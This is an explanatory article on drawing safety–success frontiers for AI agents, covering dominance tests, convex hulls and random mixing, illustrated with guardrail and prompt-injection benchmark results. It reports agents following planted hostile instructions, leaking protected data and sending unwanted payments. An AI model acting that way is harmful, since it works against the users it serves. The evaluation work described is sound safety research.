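# Convex hulls, random mixing and dominated configurations on the safety–success frontiers of AI agents

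## What does a safety–success frontier show, and how is it drawn?

A safety–success frontier is a line on a chart that compares ways of running an AI agent. Each point is one way of running it. The vertical axis shows the share of tasks the agent completes, and the horizontal axis shows the share of runs in which it does something the test counts as a violation. The line runs along the best of these points. Developers use such charts to pick a model or a safeguard, and researchers use them to argue that a new safeguard improves on older ones. There are at least three common ways to draw the line through the same points, and they give different answers about how much the agent can get done if violations must stay under some limit.

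### Agents, configurations and rates

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It reads an instruction, calls tools such as a browser or an email account, looks at the results and continues until it has finished. The model needs software, known as a harness or scaffold, to pass it inputs, execute its tool calls and return the results. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

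A configuration is one complete way of running an agent, consisting of a model, prompt, tools, guardrail and threshold. The guardrail checks what the agent is about to do and can stop it, and the threshold sets how suspicious an action must look before the guardrail does so. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) gives a similar list and adds the function that determines what counts as unsafe. This function is part of the test rather than the agent, but it is worth including because a stricter one moves the point on the chart, just as a different model does.

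Small changes to an agent's configuration can affect its safety and success. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same tasks with the same tools, first bare and then inside OpenClaw, a harness that pushes the model to keep acting until the job is done. Completion of legitimate but risky-looking tasks rose from 28.7% to 36.6%, while safety on disguised harmful tasks stayed at 99.5%. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), loosening either of two guardrail thresholds raised usefulness and lowered safety on all four models tested. Each combination of model, harness and guardrail settings therefore has its own point on the chart.

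An evaluator plots a configuration by running it on a benchmark, a set of tasks with fixed inputs and criteria for success. A grader (a script, another language model or a person) scores each run. Averaging the scores gives the unsafe-action rate and the success rate, and this pair is the configuration's operating point on that benchmark.

### Same runs or separate tasks

Evaluators measure the two rates in one of two ways. The charts look alike, so a reader has to check which method the evaluators used.

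Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AgentS4D*, scored safety and success on the same runs. They built 328 cases from 76 workplace tasks by planting hostile instructions in one of six places, such as the user's message, an uploaded file or a webpage. They ran each case once on each of 20 configurations (four harnesses crossed with five models), for 6,560 runs in all. After each run, one checker looked for the finished deliverable, and another independently looked for violations specified in advance, such as protected data in an outgoing email.

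The agents completed 93.7% of runs and committed a violation in 68.0%. Zhou and colleagues judged each run on both completion and safety, so they could also count the overlap. In 66.2% of runs, the agent completed the task but committed a violation. Only 27.3% of runs were both complete and safe, which can't be inferred from the success rate alone.

*HarmonyGuard* (2025) measures "completion under policy", the share of tasks that an agent completes while complying with the policy. The completion rate and the compliance rate do not determine this share, so a chart that plots only those two rates does not show it. For example, an agent that completes 72% of its tasks and violates the policy on 10% may have completed anywhere from 62% to 72% without a violation, depending on whether the violations fell on the tasks it completed or on the ones it failed.

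The violation rate also depends on which runs are counted. For Qwen3.7-Plus inside OpenClaw, Zhou and colleagues found violations in 46.3% of all runs. Their chart gives 58.0% because it excludes inconclusive runs and safe runs with no evidence that the agent encountered the planted instruction or defended against it.

The second design measures safety on one set of tasks and usefulness on another. Yang and colleagues built matched versions of the same workflow, including one that looks risky but is authorised and one that looks routine but is forbidden. Their two main measures are the completion rate on the first kind and the safety rate on the second. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails in a similar way, attaching each one to an agent built on GPT-5.1 and running it on 48 unsafe and 52 benign cases. Their own guardrail had a safety rate of 72.92% (35 of 48)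 and a utility rate of 90.38% (47 of 52). With samples this small, one case changes either rate by about two percentage points.

When safety and usefulness are measured on separate tasks, no run is scored for both, so there is no overlap to count. In exchange, this design produces a chart that closely matches a much older one.

### The ROC graph

That chart is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) graph, which comes from signal detection theory and is a standard tool for judging medical tests. Fawcett's *ROC Graphs* (2003) is a primer on it for machine-learning researchers. A classifier labels cases as positive or negative. Its true-positive rate is the share of real positives that it labels positive, and its false-positive rate is the share of real negatives that it wrongly labels positive. The graph has the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the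 vertical, so points further to the upper left, or "northwest", are better. A classifier that labels nothing positive is at (0, 0), one that labels everything positive is at (1, 1), and a perfect one is at (0, 1). Random guessing gives points on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Many classifiers produce a score instead of a yes or no, and lowering the score needed for a positive label traces out a curve. In Fawcett's example of ten positives and ten negatives, a threshold of 0.9 labels one real positive and no negatives as positive, which gives the point (0, 0.1). Lowering the threshold to 0.54 labels five real positives and one negative as positive, which gives (0.1, 0.5).

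For an agent, "yes" means carrying out the task. The true-positive rate is the share of benign tasks the agent completes, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmful tasks on which it acts unsafely. The do-nothing agent, which declines every task, sits at (0, 0). Papers on guardrails often reverse these labels. Lin and colleagues count an unsafe run that the guardrail catches as a true positive, and a safe run that it interrupts as a false positive. The resulting chart is a mirror image of the first, with the perfect corner in the same place, so the reversal causes little trouble if the reader notices it.

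The match does not hold at the other end of the scale. A classifier that labels everything positive reaches (1, 1), but an agent that never refuses does not, because it will fail some benign tasks for lack of skill and may fail some harmful ones too. The match also does not extend to the same-runs design, where there are no positives and negatives to sort and every run counts towards both axes. Both designs still share the classifier plot's geometry, with two averages, one better when low and the other better when high.

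### Dominance and the frontier

Suppose an evaluator has tested five configurations on one benchmark. Their operating points, written as (unsafe-action rate, success rate) in per cent, are A (2, 40), B (6, 50), C (10, 72), D (12, 60) and E (20, 80). The do-nothing agent adds a sixth point at (0, 0).

One configuration dominates another when it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. *ESCROW* (2026), a system for maintaining agents in company workflows, defines a as dominating b when o(a) ≥ o(b) in every component and o(a) ≠ o(b), where o(a) is the list of a's scores, with signs chosen so that higher is always better. Here C has the scores (72, −10) and D has (60, −12), so C dominates D and is the better choice whatever weight someone gives to safety.

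The Pareto frontier is the set of configurations that no other single configuration dominates. In the example, it contains the do-nothing agent, A, B, C and E. *ESCROW*, which uses accuracy and cost as its measures, calls such a set a "deployment menu", from which an operator picks according to risk and budget.

A frontier with more than one distinct point always rises from left to right, because a point that was further right but no higher would be dominated by its neighbour to the left and excluded. The rise therefore doesn't show whether safer agents in general get less done. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), separate judges scored safety and task progress on the same 2,688 episodes, and the models with fewer violations tended to make more progress (a rank correlation of −0.853 between violations and completion). A frontier through those models would still slope upwards, unless one model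 dominated all the others and the frontier was a single point.

No single configuration in the example dominates B, so B is on the frontier. But B's success rate is only 50%, below the 56% that the straight line from A to C reaches at B's unsafe-action rate of 6%.

### Staircase, joined dots, hull

The staircase, or step frontier, counts only configurations that someone ran. It starts at the do-nothing agent and runs right along the bottom of the chart. At 2% it jumps to A's 40%, stays flat until 6%, then jumps to B's 50%, and so on. In the terms of *Random Pareto front surfaces* (2024), it is the boundary of the region that the tested points dominate.

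The second habit is to join neighbouring frontier points with straight lines, from A to B, B to C and C to E.

The convex hull is the tightest outward-bulging boundary around the points, like a string pulled tight over them from the upper left. The string touches the do-nothing agent, A, C and E, and passes above B. D lies below all three lines.

Now set a cap, a maximum unsafe-action rate that a configuration must respect, and read the best success rate off each line.

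| Cap on unsafe actions | Staircase | Joined dots | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 4% | 40% | 45% | 48% |
| 8% | 50% | 61% | 64% |
| 15% | 72% | 76% | 76% |

At a cap of 8%, the staircase and the hull differ by 14 points of success, even though both are drawn from the same data. The gap at 1% comes entirely from the do-nothing agent at (0, 0), because the points between it and A are available under the sloping lines but not under the staircase.

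The hull also identifies the configurations that can be best under some fixed weighting of violations against success, which is why ROC analysts care about it. Suppose each percentage point of violations counts as much as λ points of success, and choose the configuration with the highest value of success − λ × unsafe. E is best when λ is below 0.8, C between 0.8 and 4, and A between 4 and 20. Above 20, it is best to do nothing. B is never best, because it beats A only if λ is below 2.5 and beats C only if λ is above 5.5. Frontier points that are best for some λ are called supported, so B is unsupported. Fawcett states the same result for classifiers, which can be optimal for some combination of error costs and class frequencies only if they lie on the hull.

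All three habits appear in work on agents. *JIT-Agent* (2026), which presents a model that writes a new harness for each task, draws its frontier as a staircase, with cost per case instead of violations on the horizontal axis. On AgentIF, a test of everyday office work, the frontier includes a configuration that scores 63.8 at $0.097 per case and another that scores 66.9 at $0.114. For a budget of $0.11 per case, the staircase gives a score of 63.8, whereas a straight line between the two points would give about 66.2.

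Zhou and colleagues draw their frontier as a dotted line connecting five of their 20 configurations. The same five lie on the frontier whether the rate covers all runs or uses their narrower base. One of them, GPT-5.5 in the Hermes harness, is in the same position as B. It is 64.6% unsafe and 97.3% complete over all runs, which puts it about half a point below the straight line between its two neighbours. That gap is less than two runs out of 328, so it could easily be noise.

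Joining the dots is the hardest of the three methods to defend. If an operator can reach any point on the line between B and C by switching between the two at random, the operator can also reach the line between A and C, which is higher. If switching is not allowed, neither line is reachable and the staircase is correct. Joining the dots does make sense when the points come from varying a single setting, such as a guardrail threshold, and the line is a guess at the results for untested values in between. That reasoning does not apply to a chart of different harnesses and models.

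The convex hull is the most explicitly defended way to draw the frontier. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) required its frontiers of cost and accuracy to be convex, so that any blend of two neighbouring agents also lies on the line. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) also drew the hull in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks. Their caption explains that a user can choose between two agents at random, say one 30% of the time and the other 70%, and get an average cost and accuracy between those of the two. They included the origin because anyone can decline to deploy an agent, which gives zero cost and zero accuracy. On a safety–success chart, an agent that does nothing provides the equivalent point, as long as the benchmark gives it no success credit for refusing. This needs checking because when Yang and colleagues pool usefulness over all their tasks,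 a safe refusal of a harmful request can count as correct handling, so an agent that refused everything could score above zero.

How much the choice matters depends on how many points are like B. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) counted them for agent workflows that assign different models to different roles, with cost and quality as the axes. Only 6 of the 15 frontier points were supported on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, but all frontier points were supported on two other benchmarks, Stack Overflow and Restaurant Test. The nine unsupported points on HotpotQA added only 0.00066 to the area under the frontier, on axes scaled to run roughly from 0 to 1, though the most isolated of them lay 0.07 away from the supported points. Omitting them would hardly affect a comparison of whole frontiers, but it might matter to someone with a fixed budget that falls in the gap.

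## How does a configuration that is simply worse come to be reported as a trade-off?

Choosing a dominated configuration means giving up safety, success or both for no gain on either measure. People still describe such configurations as trading some success for safety, usually because they compared each one only with an undefended agent, not with the other configurations.

### The dominance test

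Dominated configurations can be found by sorting all the configurations by unsafe-action rate, lowest first, with ties broken by higher success rate. A configuration stays on the list only if its success rate is higher than that of every configuration above it. Any configuration that is dropped has one above it that is at least as safe and at least as successful. The exception is when two configurations tie on both rates, since neither dominates the other and both can stay.

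In the earlier example, A, B and C raise the record to 40%, then 50%, then 72%. D comes next and drops out because its 60% is below the record. E then raises the record to 80%.

The online guardrail test by Lin and colleagues provides real data to try this on. It covers seven guardrails, including their own DreamGuard, and the same agent with no defence. The table lists the safest results first.

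| Configuration | Safety rate (unsafe cases) | Utility rate (benign cases) | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 72.92% (35 of 48) | 90.38% (47 of 52) | keep |
| TS-Guard | 66.67% (32) | 90.38% (47) | drop |
| TRACES | 56.25% (27) | 90.38% (47) | drop |
| PolicyGuard | 50.00% (24) | 80.77% (42) | drop |
| GuardAgent | 50.00% (24) | 76.92% (40) | drop |
| SafePred | 41.67% (20) | 67.31% (35) | drop |
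| AgentDoG-1.5 | 31.25% (15) | 90.38% (47) | drop |
| No defence | 18.75% (9) | 94.23% (49) | keep |

DreamGuard sets the number to beat at 47 benign cases. Three of the other guardrails match it and three fall short, so only DreamGuard and the undefended agent, with 49, are undominated. Without DreamGuard, only TS-Guard and the undefended agent would be undominated, so five of the six existing guardrails were dominated before Lin and colleagues added DreamGuard.

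This trade-off depends on very few cases. DreamGuard beats TS-Guard by three unsafe cases, 35 to 32. The undefended agent stays on the frontier because it completed 49 benign cases and DreamGuard completed 47. If DreamGuard had completed two more, it would have dominated every other configuration and there would be no trade-off.

Lin and colleagues ran the test three times with different random seeds, and DreamGuard's safety rate varied by about one case. They also report p < 0.05 for a paired comparison with TS-Guard, which is hard to get from a single run. Even if DreamGuard handled every case that TS-Guard handled and three more, an exact two-sided test would give p = 0.25. The reported figure probably pools the three runs, which repeat the same 48 cases and add no new ones. The verdict on SafePred is much better supported, since DreamGuard handled 15 more unsafe cases and completed 12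 more benign ones.

### How the misreading arises

All seven guardrails in the table are safer than the undefended agent but complete fewer benign tasks, so each looks like a trade-off when compared only with that agent. SafePred handles 11 more unsafe cases and completes 14 fewer benign ones, which a cautious operator might accept. But TS-Guard handles 12 more unsafe cases than SafePred and completes 12 more benign ones. Comparing SafePred with the undefended agent can't show that it is worse than TS-Guard on both measures, because the undefended agent is at the end of the frontier where success is highest and safety lowest. Lin and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing DreamGuard with the frontier of the existing guardrails.

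Joining all the points with a line causes a similar error. From the least safe configuration to the safest, utility falls from 94% to 67% at SafePred and then rises to 90%. Someone who looks at the first half of that line will conclude that greater safety requires a large loss of utility. But on a frontier, utility can only fall as safety increases. Where the line rises, as it does after SafePred, the point it rises from is dominated, because the next point is better on both measures.

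A fitted trend line obscures which configurations are simply worse, because it averages good and bad designs together. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation between safety and helpfulness across its training configurations (R² = 0.77), with no clear case of one configuration beating another on both. This is evidence of a trade-off, and it held even when the training aimed at both goals. Yet the trend line describes only what that training method reached, and some of the models that supplied the training data did better, scoring highly on both. One strategy that usually did well was to gather information with tools and then offer the user clear options without acting.

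The third habit is to call any loss of success "the price of safety". *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that phrase. It introduces TS-Guard, the runner-up in the table above, which judges each tool call before the agent makes it. The paper compares two ways of responding to TS-Guard's warnings. In one, based on the LlamaFirewall framework, a warning ends the task. In the other, TS-Flow, the agent receives the warning with an explanation and continues the task.

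On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads, an agent using GPT-4o with no guardrail completed 26.87% of users' tasks, and 56.16% of attacks succeeded. When a guardrail model's warning ended the task, task completion fell to 20.79% and attack success to 0.95%. When the warning was passed back to the agent instead, task completion rose to 42.78% and attack success was 1.16%. The six-point drop in task completion came from stopping the task, since the same guardrail model produced a 16-point gain when the agent could continue. An agent that follows a planted instruction often strays from the user's task, so correcting it can improve both safety and task completion.

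Strictly speaking, the version that ends the task is not dominated, because its attack rate is 0.21 percentage points lower, but the undefended agent is. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B as the agent's model, passing warnings back cut successful attacks from 17.59% to 1.79% and barely changed task completion, which went from 42.57% to 42.72%. On another benchmark, sending that agent only the safety rating, without the explanation in the full warning, raised successful attacks from 7.00% to 26.04% and lowered task completion from 58.12% to 52.45%.

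Some reported trade-offs are real, though. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) compared five policies of increasing strictness, with 45 runs of each. The three loosest prevented no violations and had a success rate of 35.6%. The fourth prevented 59.7% of violations and succeeded in 13.3% of runs, and the strictest prevented 68.1% and succeeded in 6.7%, or three runs. Each gain in prevention came with a large loss of success, so this is a trade-off. The paper describes the two strictest policies as "dominating on prevention", but they don't dominate the others in the sense used here, because they did worse on success.

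### Safeguards that move both measures the same way

A safeguard can also leave an agent both less safe and less useful. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied guardrails in which a language model forecasts the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. They compared three settings:

- **No forecast:** the agent acts on its own judgement.
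- **Optional forecast:** the agent can ask for a forecast and can ignore it.
- **Enforced forecast:** a gate checks each eligible action and sends it back for revision if the forecast is bad enough.

Four models ran in each setting. The table shows their safety and task-completion scores on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital workflows with rules about permissions and information sharing. Both are graded scores from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

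| Model | No forecast | Optional forecast | Enforced forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The optional forecast lowered both safety and completion for GLM, while either kind of forecast raised both scores for Gemini. For Terra, the enforced forecast was a trade-off, raising safety by 5.78 points and lowering completion by 4.66 points.

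Terra scored higher on both safety and completion with the enforced forecast than with the optional one, so the optional forecast is simply worse. Compared only with no forecast, however, the optional forecast looks like a trade-off, with 2.6 points more safety and 6.5 points less completion. Someone who compared each setting only with this baseline would report two trade-offs, although only the enforced forecast is one.

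Zhao and colleagues also used IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks, where the enforced forecast made GLM worse on both measures. The share of tasks it completed fell from 98.7% to 94.2%, and the share it completed with confirmed safety fell from 28.3% to 21.2%. Only completed tasks can count toward the second figure, so the drop in completion could explain some of its fall. But even among completed tasks, the share with confirmed safety fell from about 29% to 22%.

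Terra with the optional forecast also did worse on both measures, at 95.0% against 97.5% for completion and 22.0% against 27.5% for safe completion. Terra never asked for a forecast on IS-Bench, so forecasts can't have caused the drop. Either offering the tool changed the model's behavior, or two sets of runs can differ this much by chance.

Zhao and colleagues report three sets of results on HarnessAudit for the same baseline, Qwen with no forecast. Safety ranges from 76.8 to 78.8 and completion from 83.6 to 84.8, spreads of 2.0 and 1.2 points. GLM's losses with the optional forecast (1.9 and 1.5 points) are about that size, and Gemini's gains in completion are far smaller, so these results are weak evidence that forecasts hurt GLM or helped Gemini's completion. Terra's trade-off under the enforced forecast is larger and more believable.

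A forecast could plausibly do harm, because in some of the recorded runs the agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without checking further.

The evidence for a safeguard that helps on both measures is stronger. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns written company policies into a gate of fixed rules that checks each tool call without using a language model. In tests on simulated airline customer service, the share of the agent's state-changing calls, such as bookings and cancellations, that broke the policy fell from 66.3% without the gate to 2.6% with it. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, with a 95% interval for the change of −1.2 to +18.0 points. Reliability improved more clearly, as the estimated chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts rose from 23.0% to 37.0%.

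These violation rates are per call, and the gated agent made a third as many such calls on airline tasks. Violations per run also fell, from 0.94 to 0.01. Success could rise because a forbidden cancellation leaves the booking database in the wrong state, which the benchmark scores as a failed task. When the gate blocks the call, the agent can still find a correct way to finish.

On retail tasks, the gate cut the violation rate from 30.8% to 6.9%, while success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. These results can look like a trade-off because the success rate includes runs that contained a violation, which made up 52 of the 239 successful runs without the gate and 11 of the 229 with it. The share of runs that were both successful and free of violations rose from 41.0% to 47.8% with the gate. Most of that gain depends on a strict reading of the rule that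 customers must confirm each change. On a looser reading, the share was already 47.1% without the gate.

Yu and colleagues also compared several defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Tool filtering, which limits the tools available for each task, cut successful attacks from 46.5% to 11.8% and lowered completion of attack-free tasks from 79.2% to 58.3%. Their gate did better on both measures, stopping all the attacks and completing 70.8% of the attack-free tasks, so tool filtering looks like a trade-off only when it is compared with the undefended agent alone. The undefended agent is also dominated, because repeating the user's prompt gave fewer successful attacks (31.9%) and slightly more completed tasks (83.3%).

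That leaves the gate and the repeated prompt, and Yu and colleagues rightly call the choice between them a trade-off. But if success means completing the user's task during an attack, the gate also has the highest success rate, at 67.4%, so the frontier is a single point.

On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the gate cut successful attacks from 70.5% to zero, but it also cut task completion from 90.5% to 14.3%. Its rules block actions on targets that the user didn't name, and many legitimate Slack tasks require the agent to find the target by reading messages. Even so, one version of the rules lost more tasks than necessary. When the rules were compiled from a limited vocabulary of conditions, 18.1% of attacks got through and the agent completed 28.6% of tasks. With a larger vocabulary, 14.3% of attacks got through and the agent completed 57.1% of tasks.

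*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026), written by employees of the company that developed the guardrail, reports a smaller improvement. Across four models, checking tool calls in advance and letting the agent revise its plan reduced unsafe runs from 10.6% to 7.1%, while completion stayed nearly the same (71.3% against 70.2%). A chart in the same paper puts completion at 34–38%, but also shows little change. The results varied by model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a simpler check on the agent's text left 2.4% of runs unsafe, compared with 6.0% for the full system.

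### Paying more for the same or less

The same test works with cost in place of violations. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning effort (how much a model thinks before it acts) in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. More effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Their abstract describes this as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. If the extra effort costs more, the lower setting dominates even when accuracy is tied.

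Those models date from 2025, and newer evidence is more favorable to reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) finds, across eight models and four benchmarks, that more effort often raises total success, although it can fail tasks that less effort solves. Starting at the lowest level and raising it only after a failure did at least as well as always using the highest level, for every model and benchmark. It also had a lower median cost on three of the benchmarks. This only works when the agent gets a reliable signal that it has failed.

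A benchmark can also be too easy to show whether extra effort helps. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tested five effort levels on two software tasks, and every level got the same score. On one task, the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest, so the lowest dominates there. But the model already got full marks at the default setting, so the comparison is weak evidence about harder tasks.

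More thinking can make an agent less safe when its environment keeps changing while it thinks. In *RT-Safe* (2026), which tests agents that navigate in real time, raising effort from the default to the highest level increased collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode. The agents caused slightly fewer collisions themselves, but more happened while they were still deciding. Task success rose from 94.1% to 94.8%, a difference of about two episodes in 288 (eight models on 36 tasks). The dominance test would keep the high-effort setting because of those two episodes, which is a reason to look at the size of the differences as well as at which configurations survive the test.

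### A third measure

A configuration that is worse on both safety and success can still be worth having if it is cheaper, faster or better at preventing one serious kind of harm. This is a fair defence of the configuration if someone names the extra measure and reports it.

Terra's optional forecast can avoid being dominated if token use counts as a third measure. On HarnessAudit, the enforced forecast used about 850,000 tokens per task on average across the models, compared with 288,000 for the optional forecast and 135,000 for no forecast. If Terra's usage was near the average, its optional forecast provided some extra safety with fewer tokens than the enforced forecast, which therefore no longer dominates it. GLM's optional forecast is still dominated, because it did worse on both safety and success than a setting that used fewer tokens.

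Speed gives no reason to prefer most of the other guardrails in Lin and colleagues' table to DreamGuard, which took 0.016 seconds per check on the benchmark from which they drew their 100 cases. SafePred took 19.4 seconds, GuardAgent 5.3 and AgentDoG-1.5 0.8. TRACES and PolicyGuard took less than a tenth of a second but were still slower than DreamGuard. The timing comparison leaves out TS-Guard, so it doesn't show whether TS-Guard is faster.

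A third measure, such as running time, can also separate configurations that are otherwise similar. Yu and colleagues compared their gate with a language model that reads the conversation and checks each state-changing call. On airline tasks the two had similar success rates, 47.6% and 47.2%, but runs took 21.3 seconds with the gate and 37.1 with the language model.

The type of harm is harder to handle, because a single unsafe-action rate counts every violation equally. Kapoor and colleagues point out a related problem with success rates on web benchmarks, where an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details both score zero. A guardrail that is worse overall might still be the best one against fraud, but Lin and colleagues' test includes only two unsafe cases of fraud and credential abuse, far too few to show this.

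The definition of a successful attack can also hide harm. Yu and colleagues' gate has an attack success rate of zero on banking tasks, yet in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent sent an unwanted payment to someone the user had paid before. The benchmark didn't count these as successful attacks because the attacker didn't achieve their goal.

Adding measures also makes the dominance test easier to pass. If eight configurations have random scores that are unrelated across measures, an average of 2.7 are undominated on two measures, 4.5 on three and 5.8 on four. With enough measures, nearly every configuration is best at something, so doing well on a measure chosen after the results are in is weak evidence that a configuration offers a real trade-off.

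Averages can also hide where a configuration loses. *MoMHa* (2026) compares agent harnesses on accuracy, safety and token use, and adds separate charts for 17 domains because the combined chart doesn't show which measure each rival harness loses on.

The extra measure also has to reflect ordinary use. Kapoor and colleagues recorded how long their agents took but did not rely on the times, because running so many agents in parallel can cause delays that a normal user wouldn't see.

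## When does a random choice between two configurations reach the line between them?

No single configuration dominates B, but a random mix of A and C does better. Suppose an operator tosses a fair coin before each task and runs A on heads and C on tails. The average unsafe-action rate is then 6%, the same as B's, and the average success rate is 56%, six points above B's. This mix is the point on the convex hull directly above B. C still has a 10% unsafe-action rate on the roughly half of tasks it runs, and the average is lower only because A's rate on the rest is 2%.

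### The mixing theorem

The idea comes from work on classifiers. Scott, Niranjan and Prager proved in *Realisable Classifiers* (1998) that choosing at random between two classifiers' outputs, case by case, can reach any point on the straight line between them on the ROC graph, and so any false-positive rate between theirs. A technical report they wrote with a fourth colleague, *Maximum Realisable Performance* (1998), describes the same method. They also pointed to a parallel in classical statistics. A test on discrete data may offer false-alarm rates of 3% and 7% but none in between, and a coin toss on the borderline outcome can produce exactly 5%.

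For agents, the theorem concerns two configurations X and Y, with unsafe-action rates u_X and u_Y and success rates s_X and s_Y. Before each task, the operator picks Y with probability p and X otherwise. The mix then has an unsafe-action rate of (1 − p)u_X + p·u_Y and a success rate of (1 − p)s_X + p·s_Y. The proof takes three lines:

1. On any single task i, the mix acts unsafely with probability (1 − p)u_X(i) + p·u_Y(i), because the coin picks X or Y with the same chances whatever the task is.
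2. Averaging over tasks leaves p unchanged, so the overall rate is (1 − p)u_X + p·u_Y.
3. The same steps with the same p give the success rate, so the pair of rates lies a fraction p of the way along the straight line from X to Y.

Choosing between A and C with a fair coin gives expected values of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 for violations and 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 72 = 56 for success.

An operator who has to respect a cap can work backwards to the coin's weight:

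p = (cap − u_X) / (u_Y − u_X)

For a cap of 8%, mixing A and C requires p = (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. Running C on three-quarters of the tasks and A on the rest gives a success rate of 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 72 = 64%, the hull's value at that cap. For a cap of 1%, X is the do-nothing agent and Y is A. The operator declines half the tasks at random, runs A on the rest, and completes 20% of all tasks.

The two configurations should be neighbours on the hull, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out. Mixing A with E at p = 8/18 also gives a 10% unsafe-action rate, but its success rate is only about 58%, compared with 72% for C alone at the same unsafe-action rate. Mixing more than two configurations is unnecessary. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) proves that with two measures, every Pareto-optimal point in the kind of decision problem it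 studies is a mix of at most two corner points.

Scott and colleagues also tested whether the coin works on new data. They first measured a simple classifier on 5,000 artificial cases, drew the hull, and then applied the coin to 5,000 fresh cases. They repeated this with thyroid patients' records, using two classifiers whose ROC curves crossed, and with satellite images, using five sets of features. Each time, the mixed classifiers' results were close to the predicted hull. The researchers judged the match from charts and didn't report a statistical test, but the theorem makes any other result unlikely when the fresh cases come from the same source as the old ones.

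Their curve on the artificial data was slightly jagged because the theorem describes averages, and the results of a finite number of tosses vary around them. Over 100 tasks, the fair coin picks C between 40 and 60 times in about 96% of cases. An operator can remove this variation by shuffling a list with exactly 50 entries for each configuration.

Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* builds a method on the convex hull. It keeps only the classifiers at the hull's corners and chooses among them once someone knows how harmful each type of error is or what false-positive rate is permitted. If the required point lies between two corners, the system makes a weighted random choice between those two classifiers for each case. The paper connects this method to game theory and statistical decision theory, which had already used such convex sets to represent optimal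 strategies.

With agents, the operator has to make the random choice before the task begins. Scott and colleagues could run both classifiers on a patient's record and keep one of the answers, but an agent sends emails and edits files as it works, so running both configurations would leave the side effects of both even if the operator kept only one result.

### How the argument reached AI agents

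In agent evaluation, the argument first appeared in comparisons of accuracy and cost. In 2024, researchers at Princeton compared coding agents on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and plotted accuracy against the price of the model calls. Their *Appendix for the article AI leaderboards are no longer useful* justifies the chart's convex hull by noting that a user can pick agent 1 with probability p and agent 2 with probability 1 − p. *AI Agents That Matter*, which reports a similar analysis, then made convexity part of its definition of the frontier.

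The Princeton appendix describes every agent the researchers ran, and none is a random mix. They relied on the mathematics of mixing instead, which is reasonable here because both axes show averages and every agent faced the same problems. But this means they measured only the corners and predicted the points along the sloping lines.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) treats the question more fully, for a system that detects prompts asking Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. The system first uses a probe, a small, cheap classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below one threshold and as an attack if the score is above a second. If the score falls between them, the system asks a language model, which costs much more. Each pair of thresholds gives a point with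 a cost and an error rate, and a finite set of test prompts produces a finite set of these points.

An appendix to the paper compares three ways to fill the gaps between those points: the staircase, a straight line, and a curve that is better for the operator than the line.

Kramár and colleagues choose the straight line. The operator can reach it by sending a random share of prompts to each of two threshold pairs, so the staircase understates what the operator can achieve. Random choices among the existing threshold pairs can't do better, because every such choice produces a weighted average of the plotted points, which can't lie outside their hull. They add that a system trained to recognise which prompts to pass on might beat the line, but that would be a new system with its own training cost.

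They build the frontier from segments along which only one of the two thresholds changes. Two neighbouring corners therefore disagree only on prompts whose scores fall between that threshold's two values, so choosing randomly between the corners affects only those prompts.

### Caps may need a coin, but weights never do

Kramár and colleagues recommend a system that does not choose randomly between configurations. Their appendix explains that they wanted the lowest error, and any goal that is a weighted sum of the two measures has its best value at a corner of the hull, which is a single configuration.

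In the running example, suppose each percentage point of violations counts as much as three points of success. A then scores 40 − 3 × 2 = 34, and C scores 72 − 3 × 10 = 42. Their fair mix scores 56 − 3 × 6 = 38, halfway between. A mix's score is always an average of the two scores, so it can't exceed the better one. If each point of violations counts as much as four points of success, A, C and every mix of them score 32, so choosing at random doesn't change the score.

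A cap, by contrast, rules out using C alone even when C has the higher score. With a cap of 6%, the best single configuration is B, at 50%, but mixing A and C reaches 56%. Provost and Fawcett make the same distinction for classifiers. Maximising true positives under a limit on false positives may require a point between corners, whereas minimising the expected cost of errors never does. They extend the argument to staffing, where a team that can review only K alerts a day also faces a cap. For any K, the hull, including the points between its corners, gives the maximum number of real cases the team can catch.

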